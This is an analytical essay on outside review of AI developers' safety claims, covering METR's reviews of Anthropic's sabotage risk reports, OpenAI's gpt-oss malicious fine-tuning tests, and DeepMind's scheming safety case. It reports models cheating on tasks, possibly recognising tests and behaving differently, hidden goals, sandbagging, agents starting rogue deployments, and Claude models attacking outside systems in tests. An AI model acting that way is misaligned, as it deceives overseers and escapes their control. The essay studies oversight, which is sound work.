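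Anthropic makes a firmer promise about compliance, saying it "will commission" an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. G42 likewise promised annual external compliance reviews when it launched its framework. This kind of promise is easier to make because someone checking a company's procedures can't conclude that its reasoning about a model is wrong.

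### Who approves the reviewer's text

In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the work. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. It could freely publish anything that depended only on access the public now has, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. For this reason, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

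METR's candour helps, but OpenAI's veto still makes a reassuring post weaker evidence that the risk is low. If METR had concluded from private information that the risk was high, OpenAI could have blocked publication, and readers can't tell whether it would have.

METR also had little time. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and a later one on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most critical of METR's written questions on 10 November. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

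METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report took more than nine weeks, from 20 August to late October 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft, a critical review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and samples of data from its alignment tests. METR staff could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel and had permission to talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about its tests of an early version of the model. At first only a small team at METR could see the material, but the team could later discuss it with METR's other core staff.

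Here too, a non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says that reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about its conduct during the review, but it doesn't say whether it will still read the text first. A short check for trade secrets is reasonable, but the contract should limit the company to that check, because an informal understanding does little to protect a reviewer once the two sides are in dispute.

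### What METR had to take on trust

METR can run a model on its own tasks and count the failures. The count could be misleading if, for example, the developer had trained the model to suppress an ability, or if the developer's engineers had a tool that made the model far more capable. METR can't rule out these possibilities from outside, so it sends the developer an assurance checklist of the assumptions behind its assessment and asks the developer to confirm each one and explain its answer.

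The checklist for Anthropic had ten main items. METR wanted confirmation, among other things, that:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) would look misleadingly innocent.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in a test.
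- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
- Anthropic had not withheld anything else that researchers would consider essential.

METR sent OpenAI a similar checklist and published a summary of the answers. OpenAI said, for instance, that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, and that it wasn't relying on the model for critical safety functions. OpenAI also shared confidential information about METR's assumptions on how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months, but the summary gives no details. METR writes that it had "not independently verified these statements" and assumed they were true.

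METR's conclusion that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk therefore depends on OpenAI's honesty and on whether the people who answered knew the facts. The second condition is easy to overlook in a large company, where different teams train, test and monitor a model. Anthropic, for example, had to correct an answer about its training methods after METR asked for more detail.

With Anthropic, METR could publish the questions but not the answers. In return, it could check the answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's responses, so that it could compare the two accounts. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had managed to interview only one person, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The method is good, but one interview is very little evidence. METR also asked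 whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the risk report. Anthropic said it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks, and METR again had to take the company's word.

When METR released the review, it acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its current practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. Written assurances are still better than none, because a false answer in writing creates a record that an employee may later see and dispute. METR asked Anthropic to let its staff read the answers, but this deters lying only if employees who know the truth read them and are willing to speak up.

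### A report the companies could not veto

METR obtained better publication terms for a pilot study in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on which non-public facts METR could publish. It then wrote a single report on the industry.

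The companies had no right to approve METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits after their comments. METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make such deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them, but expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

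The companies still had a good deal of influence, because each could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. For example, if six companies had joined and two had left after METR found serious problems at them, readers would still have seen a report on four companies.

Participants could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

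METR also admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out claims one can't defend is good practice, but leaving out comparisons is a bigger loss, because readers may well want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

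A commenter on METR's post wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That is probably true as long as companies can refuse to take part without serious consequences. The pilot shows that a reviewer can still win control over what it writes, but only about the information each company chooses to release.

### Confidentiality and the statement on redactions

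Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Anthropic argues that some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Publishing exactly how a company's filters recognise a dangerous question about a pathogen, for example, would help people get round them. Confidentiality can also improve the review, because a company that had to publish everything it showed METR would probably show METR less.

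However, the company decides what counts as sensitive, and it has a stake in that decision because a bad test result may also be commercially sensitive. Secrecy also limits how many people can find mistakes. If only one small team sees the evidence, it may miss a flaw that a specialist elsewhere would have spotted.

Anthropic and METR found a partial solution in 2025. METR read the sabotage report both with and without the proposed redactions, and commented in public on four things:

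1. What kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much.
2. Whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave.
3. Whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's.
4. Whether any of the missing material mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic has since written the same four questions into its policy. In version 3.4, it also promises to disclose each redaction, so readers can at least see where something is missing.

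METR found the redactions small and reasonable. They covered the filtering of training data, training methods, differences between generations of models, and internal research. But METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted material on how the company had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between certain models. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of Claude Opus 4's increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The public can't see the number but knows that an outsider has seen it and considers it important. METR could not directly verify the estimate.

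Such a statement covers only what the company wrote down and then removed. If Anthropic had left an awkward result out of both versions, METR would have found no difference between them. The last item in the checklist above is meant to catch such omissions, but the company itself answers it.

A company can give reviewers more access without letting them disclose more. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026. In a separate project, METR spent about 11 weeks analysing the company's internal data on the speed of its research. NDTV reports that METR called its access to the data "unprecedented", but that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. The public learned that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Outside specialists would need the redacted details to dispute that figure.

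## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published reviews of three of Anthropic's arguments about risk. METR printed each objection beside the claim it concerned, whereas the public has never seen what Rolls-Royce's reviewers wrote. In 2026 METR also listed objections that it had dropped after Anthropic revised the text or promised to. Readers can therefore see how a peer reviewer challenges a frontier developer's reasoning and where the developer made concessions.

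### METR's grading scheme

METR judges each major claim in a risk report in three ways:

- *Adequacy of information*: has Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or has it left ambiguities that it could easily clear up?
- *Analytical rigour*: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic as confident as the evidence allows and no more?
- *Agreement*: does METR believe the claim, given the evidence in the report or from other sources?

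The answers can differ for a single claim. Suppose a company reports clearly that its model failed one easy test and concludes that the model is harmless. The information would be adequate and the reasoning poor, but METR might still agree with the conclusion if it had run fifty harder tests of its own.

METR also grades each objection by severity. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A *significant* issue adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A *critical* issue probably would affect the key conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews.

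### The 2025 review of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Anthropic (2025) considered nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 could commit sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models or distorting the information that reaches government decision-makers. It made three general claims that counted against all nine:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
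2. On complex tasks, Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone instructs it to.
3. Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

METR agreed with claim 1 and mostly agreed with claims 2 and 3. It also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low for both Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1.

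The main disagreement was about how much claim 2 supports claim 3. Claim 3 relies heavily on Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests for behaviour and goals that the developer did not intend. A model that recognised the tests could behave well during them and differently afterwards. Because of claim 2, Anthropic thought Opus 4 couldn't keep up this deception without being detected. But claim 2 is about complex tasks, and METR objected that Anthropic hadn't said how complex. Recognising a test might be simple. If so, claim 2 could be true and still support claim 3 much less than Anthropic thought.

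Anthropic had some evidence on this point from an automated audit, in which Opus 4 showed clear written signs of suspecting a test in about 5% of conversations. It behaved much the same in those conversations as in the rest. METR's argument implies, however, that 5% is a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing about it.

Newer models soon made METR's objection look stronger. Late in the review, Anthropic saw warning signs of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It said the report did not straightforwardly cover either model, partly because both were more aware of being tested.

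METR listed three significant issues. Two concerned the argument above, and the third was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. That difficulty depends on the company's own precautions, so a reader can't assume it is high.

In several of the minor issues, Anthropic used sound evidence to support the wrong point. Anthropic treated the model's susceptibility to trick prompts as a sign that it was unreliable at complex work, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. Anthropic was also reassured by exercises in which its auditors found flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR found the auditors' success unsurprising, because the flaws were broad, common and easy to trigger, and said it showed little about whether they could find rarer or more sophisticated ones.

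In later work, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to openly sabotage the company, to test whether its audits would detect it. METR had raised a similar question, but it was more worried about subtle misbehaviour than overt.

Based on these objections, METR recommended that Anthropic record incidents more carefully and share them with reviewers, so that a statement such as "we found nothing concerning" would be more convincing. It also wanted Anthropic to test capabilities on harder tasks, ones that take tens or hundreds of hours, and to check its monitors against models known to misbehave. Finally, it suggested that Anthropic predict each model's performance in advance, so that any surprise would be easy to see.

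### Why 17 and 6 became 9 and 3

An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. METR notes that some of the issues in the published version were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 must have been removed. Anthropic also addressed some points that METR had raised in conversation or in other messages, and these may not have been counted in either version.

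An issue can also disappear without the model becoming any safer, if the company explains its evidence better, tones down a claim, or persuades the reviewer that the objection was mistaken. Anthropic says its edits after 20 August 2025 focused on clarifying the existing situation, not on introducing new safeguards. The lower count is therefore good evidence that the report improved, but it provides very little evidence about the risk.

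The same caution applies to the two 2026 reviews. The table gives the number of issues in the earlier and later versions of each review. The 2026 figures come from counting the issues that METR lists.

| Review | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
| May 2026, automated research | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

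The rows aren't comparable because the reports differ in length and subject. The May review has the fewest issues in its earlier version but is the most critical of the three.

### What METR's questions uncovered

METR's most valuable contribution in 2025 was probably prompting Anthropic to correct a claim about Opus 4's training. Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to look for bad intentions, which works less well if training has rewarded the model, even indirectly, for leaving them out. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

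Anthropic blamed "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It said that working with METR "helped accelerate" some changes in its practices. It also said that it had moved away from this kind of training in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Both organisations describe the correction, so it is well documented. METR's influence on how Anthropic trains its models is less certain. The word "accelerate" suggests that Anthropic would have made the changes anyway, and outsiders can't tell how much sooner it made them.

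#### The internal stress-testing review

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote a parallel review. Sam Bowman, the first author of the risk report, describes their work in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The team had all the information that Bowman and his coauthors had, checked the facts, and analyzed many of the results itself. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

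The training error is the clearest case of a problem that METR's review revealed and the internal review missed, because Anthropic says nobody had noticed it before METR asked. This is a little surprising, since the internal reviewers worked at the same company as the people who trained the model. Perhaps insiders thought they already knew the answer. METR lacked their background knowledge, so it had to ask for a written answer and then for the details behind it.

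The internal team could reanalyse the underlying results on a larger scale than METR could. But Anthropic doesn't credit the internal team with any particular correction in its public summary, so it is hard to say what the extra access achieved. METR had also read a draft of the internal review, so the two groups may not have arrived independently at any objections they share.

#### Anthropic's reply

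In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) say they largely agree with both reviews but don't endorse every concern. They think more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but chose to publish rather than wait for consensus. They also say the drafting and the reviews led them to "substantially revise" their threat models (accounts of how harm could occur).

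The reply is frank but general, and it does not accept or reject METR's twelve remaining issues one by one. The report's appendix is more specific. It lists ten projects that would give more assurance about Opus 4 and similar models. One would screen out test material that looks artificial, which is directly relevant to METR's main objection. Anthropic had already tried this on its newer models and expected to need more work. Anthropic doesn't say whether METR or the internal team suggested any of the ten projects.

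### The March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Anthropic sent its report on 11 February, received METR's draft review two weeks later, and returned a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions and published both reviews.

Anthropic's argument now had four general claims. In METR's first review, the verdicts were:

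- *Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own.* METR mostly agreed.
- *The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.* METR agreed.
- *Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.* METR was uncertain.
- *Limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult, given Anthropic's safeguards.* METR agreed, with significant issues about the reasoning.

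METR accepted that the tests had found nothing, but was unsure whether they would have found something if it had been there. The result is reassuring only if they would have, and METR thought the evidence, taken together, did not strongly support that.

METR gave two main reasons. First, Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth how often the model recognised them or whether this changed its behaviour. Second, METR knew of mild misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that the alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that there might be more. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR warns that this comparison is rough because it used different infrastructure and different methods of detecting cheating for the two models.

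METR's second major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR asked for predictions that a test could prove wrong, such as which long tasks the model would be unable to finish.

#### What the correspondence settled

METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and Anthropic's private answers settled some of them. In the first review, METR marked three issues as resolved by private correspondence and downgraded another from significant to minor. The downgraded issue concerned a scan of Anthropic's training exercises for anything that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed for 4% of the exercises, but that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. The review disclosed the 4% figure, which readers would not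 have learned from the risk report.

In one of its answers, Anthropic said that its experiments on the model's ability to complete hidden side tasks had some methodological flaws, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability, but also slightly more inclined to expect that other experiments in the report had flaws nobody had caught.

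#### What changed between the versions

In its review of the revised report, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already resolved. One significant issue was that Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, as the source of bad goals, although such goals could plausibly arise at other stages. In the other, METR had asked Anthropic to say more clearly which abilities sabotage would require. METR raised its verdict on the first general claim to full agreement.

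METR still rated the third claim "uncertain" after the revision. Anthropic could clarify its argument in three weeks of correspondence, but it would have needed new experiments to show how the model's awareness of tests affected its behaviour. METR recommended work on this in October 2025 and again in March 2026.

METR also compared the 2026 report with the 2025 one and noticed an omission that a reviewer who had seen only the 2026 text could easily have missed. In 2025 Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its conclusion would still apply to later models. One was that no other major AI developer, where safeguards might be weaker, was using Claude at scale. METR found no such condition in the 2026 report and asked Anthropic to restore it, but METR's objection remained after the revision.

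In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that automated supervisors checked 10% of the code edits and commands that its coding tool made for most employees, though each check also covered earlier steps. It listed broader monitoring of internal use among its ten projects and thought this could reduce the risk substantially. In March 2026, METR was still recommending that Anthropic increase monitoring of the tool from 10% to nearly 100%. Both wanted more monitoring, but coverage appears to have stayed about the same for months.

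METR also recommended some new practices. It suggested setting aside some alignment tests and never using them to improve a model, because repeated adjustment can teach a model to pass particular tests without making it generally better behaved. It also advised using several different AI models for important automated checks, so that one model's blind spot would matter less.

METR directs readers to its first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This is a good rule for any reviewer, because if only the later review were available, the company would appear to have made fewer mistakes and the public would have less evidence that the review had achieved anything.

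### The May 2026 review on automated research

The third review covers one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim.

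Anthropic's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. A survey of 16 staff shows that Opus 4.6 can't easily be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher.
2. So Opus 4.6 isn't close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model isn't close to automating dangerous research elsewhere.
4. If the model can't fully automate research, the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low.

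METR commented most on the survey. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become such a replacement within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A 40% chance would be alarming, but if all 16 employees had believed that was the chance, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

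The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the capability level being assessed, and employees read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and an option such as "below 1%" or a free choice of percentage. Based on its own experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people accurately judge how AI affects their work.

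#### The missing answer

Five of the 16 employees initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Three thought a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. It corrected this in May, after Anthropic told it privately that one of the five had not directly answered the question a second time. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR called the presentation a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

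One answer out of 16 doesn't change the overall result much, but a second look can be worthwhile even with the same reviewer, since METR had examined the survey in March and repeated the mistake. METR had also worried in March that the follow-up might have pressured employees. By May it had seen summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think the pressure was strong, so it kept the concern only as a minor issue.

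METR again wrote two versions of its review. In the updated version, it removed the significant issue about the missing answer and one minor issue because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. The shorter list therefore assumes that Anthropic made the promised changes, which readers can check against its revised report.

### A true conclusion and a supported one

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low and that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. It was uncertain only about whether the lack of full automation was enough to make the risk low. For example, progress might become dangerously fast if AI systems ran every experiment and analysed every result, even if people still chose the general direction.

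METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but rejected the argument for it. METR had its own measurements of the model, and it knew that the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. METR says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without such outside evidence.

This also explains why METR found no critical issues. METR defines a critical issue as one that makes it disagree with the key conclusion, or that is likely to affect that conclusion. Because outside evidence had already persuaded METR, even a serious gap in Anthropic's argument could count only as significant. METR acknowledges that without this evidence it would probably have requested much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers were not good enough. The severity grades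 therefore partly reflect what METR knew from elsewhere, and the absence of critical issues does not show that Anthropic's argument works.

The weak survey matters even if Opus 4.6 is safe in this respect and nobody was harmed, because a developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public has used it for months. At that point the company has only its own evidence and whatever outside testers have had time to find. If Anthropic used the same survey for a much more capable model, 16 employees could again choose "unlikely" and this time be wrong.

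Months of public use are better evidence that a model can't automate a whole field of research than that it has no hidden goals. Some of its many users would very likely notice such an ability and say so, but the worry about hidden goals is that the model would behave well while people were watching. In its March review, METR relied partly on the absence of major incidents during several weeks of public use and said it would have been less confident otherwise, but a few weeks without major incidents are rather weak evidence against deliberate sabotage.

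Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either 2026 review. It let both be published even though METR had called the company's evidence inadequate, which speaks well of Anthropic. METR wants future agreements to limit Anthropic to redacting sensitive information.

### Later risk reports

Anthropic has continued to publish risk reports, including one for Claude Mythos Preview in April, which it revised three days later (Anthropic, 2026). One correction clarified that Anthropic staff had tested the defences of only one key component of a monitoring system. The changelog lists the changes but not who noticed the problem. METR's May review explicitly excludes Mythos Preview.

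According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a further report released in August included a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. An unreleased internal model scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A numerical score is closer to what METR had asked for than a vote by 16 employees, though METR's advice may not be why Anthropic introduced the test.

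As of December 2026, METR does not seem to have published a graded review of either report. Its work with Anthropic has expanded in other ways, including the analysis of research speed and the employee-like access described earlier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from around the start of September, mentions a plan for METR to review incidents in which Claude models attacked outside systems during tests. METR would then be investigating past failures rather than judging a forecast.

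## Outside reviews of OpenAI's tests and Google DeepMind's safety case

METR published its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports when the public was already using the models. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download, OpenAI invited outsiders to comment on its plan for testing the larger one while it could still change the tests. In April 2026 another group published a review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, based almost entirely on public documents.

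DeepMind doesn't appear to have commissioned the second review, so it is closer to uninvited criticism than to peer review. But a DeepMind researcher clarified the main claim before the work began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers could question anything, though they had little reason to expect DeepMind to answer. OpenAI's reviewers had a very narrow brief but could get experiments changed.

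### Why open weights called for worst-case testing

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or cut off a customer after something goes wrong. It can do neither once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges this limitation and the risk that determined attackers could retrain the models to stop refusing dangerous requests or to become better at causing harm.

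Testing only the released version of an open-weight model would miss much of the risk, because a malicious party could modify it. OpenAI argues that tests should cover a reasonable range of such modifications. It therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests and to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a large computing budget. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions did not reach the "High" level in the company's Preparedness Framework.

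That conclusion depends on how good the attack was. If OpenAI had trained the model badly, or on the wrong material, the result would have looked reassuring only because the attack was weak. A company that wants to release a model has some incentive to overlook such mistakes.

### A narrow brief and 14 business days

OpenAI chose three reviewers: METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper on the method, along with non-public details of the training data and test set-up, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. METR says the reviewers also saw transcripts from o4-mini, an existing OpenAI model on which the company had already tried the method. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b in light of their advice.

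OpenAI's guidelines limited what the reviewers could recommend. A suggestion had to concern catastrophic risk, help draw out the model's dangerous abilities or add a test, and be feasible within 14 business days with obtainable data. An earlier version also invited ideas for safeguards. METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider what might happen if a better-resourced group increased the model's abilities, perhaps by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version for others to build on.

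The time limit makes sense, since a team that plans to release next month has little use for advice that takes six months to carry out. Leaving out the release decision is harder to defend, because publishing weights is the one step that OpenAI could not undo.

### Counting the recommendations

OpenAI received 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high urgency. METR made 17 of the recommendations. It writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine of those 17, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The difference may be one further recommendation that METR judged partly addressed. OpenAI doesn't say in its appendix on the review which reviewer made which recommendation.

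The figures are also inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made only five between them. But METR labelled six of its own as high urgency, so six of the 12 that OpenAI counted as high urgency would have to come from those five. Perhaps OpenAI merged overlapping recommendations and kept the highest label any reviewer had given. The discrepancy makes "half adopted" a rough figure.

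OpenAI describes ten adopted recommendations in the appendix, one fewer than its total. They can be sorted by what the company did about them:

| Kind of change | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| New or changed experiments (5) | Added training data and a new test on faults in laboratory procedures; updated its virology tests; let the model make several attempts in hacking tests and kept the best; tried training data that resembled an important biology test; checked its training settings with in-house researchers |
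| More detailed results (2) | Showed how scores rise with more attempts; separated refusals from other failures |
| Clearer explanation (3) | Stated its assumptions about attackers with few resources; described its human experts and how it calculated their scores; explained why it kept a disputed biology test, and reran an older model on it |

Half of the adopted items changed the experiments, which is more substantial than editing the text. METR confirms several of these changes. For instance, it reports that an earlier version of the biology test ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problem and reran all the models. Because both OpenAI and METR describe these changes, they are much better documented than anything Rolls-Royce's reviewers may have achieved.

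OpenAI says it added plots of scores against the number of attempts for both biology and hacking, but METR found them for only one test in the published paper. METR still counted its recommendation as implemented.

OpenAI was much more willing to improve its existing tests than to add new ones. By METR's count, it implemented five of seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, but only two of six on additional tests. The 14-day deadline can't fully explain the difference, because only recommendations feasible within that time were in scope.

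### The reasons OpenAI gave for saying no

OpenAI told METR why it had not adopted some of the recommendations. It has publicly given reasons for three of the 11 it rejected, all labelled high urgency.

One reviewer recommended letting the model make several attempts in every test and choosing the best one. OpenAI replied that it had done part of this elsewhere and expected limited gains from repeating everything. That reason is plausible, but the recommendation was meant to find out whether the gains would be limited. OpenAI also lists its use of the technique in hacking tests among the recommendations it adopted, so nearly the same idea appears on both the adopted and not-adopted lists.

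The reviewer also recommended that OpenAI calculate a combined score for a closed model and an open model used together. A closed model might do most of a harmful task, and an open model could then supply the few steps it refused. OpenAI answered that its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used for testing, so the calculation would show little about malicious ones. This is a good reason not to do the calculation, but it also means that OpenAI couldn't answer the reviewer's question with these tests, and the question remains unanswered.

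The last recommendation OpenAI rejected was about ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. A reviewer advised OpenAI to stop using the test to decide whether a model had reached the High level, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI said the test provided unique information, that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.

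That choice mattered a lot because without ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that a model about as good as its earlier model o3 was still below High. As METR points out, o3 had already scored above the expert baseline in the other three biology tests. OpenAI may well be right about the unique signal, but it also had an interest in keeping the one test that its models still failed. A new test, TroubleshootingBench, weakens this suspicion. OpenAI built it from procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, and every model scored below its expert mark of 36.4%.

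### The threshold that METR could not see

METR considers five of its six high-urgency recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed, although the sixth seems to match an item that OpenAI lists as adopted. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and for the reasons behind them. OpenAI answered that it uses "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

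The missing criteria matter because a model can beat one expert score and fall short of another. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI compared scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score. METR could advise OpenAI on how to get the best performance out of the model, but it couldn't tell what performance would have changed the classification.

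METR suggests a compromise in which a company keeps updating its thresholds as tests improve, but shares the current ones with the public or outside reviewers before each round of testing. The company could not then move a threshold after seeing the score.

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, and METR made one material edit as a result. METR's discussion of the recommendation on criteria had referred to differences between the draft and published versions of OpenAI's paper. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. But the deleted material was about the recommendation on which the two organisations disagreed most, and readers can't find out what OpenAI changed in its paper.

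### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developer did not intend. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe and criticise it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The argument has this form:

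1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

DeepMind supported step 2 with five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its circumstances, such as how the system it runs on works, and its ability to use that knowledge.

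The logic is valid. If severe harm requires two abilities and the model lacks one, there will be no severe harm. DeepMind also avoids the much harder task of showing that the model has good goals, because it only has to show that the model couldn't do much damage with bad ones. The reviewers praise the case's clear structure and commend DeepMind for releasing the tests. They also say the case is more explicit about its weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a model.

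### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield developed with a colleague, Rushby. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains its parts and gives "The train is safe" as an example of a *claim*. *Evidence* for the claim might be a set of braking results, and the *argument* is the reason good braking on a test track supports a claim about passengers. A *defeater* is a doubt about, or objection to, any of these. If the engineers tested only empty trains, the results may not apply to full ones. They can resolve this defeater by testing a full train or narrowing the claim.

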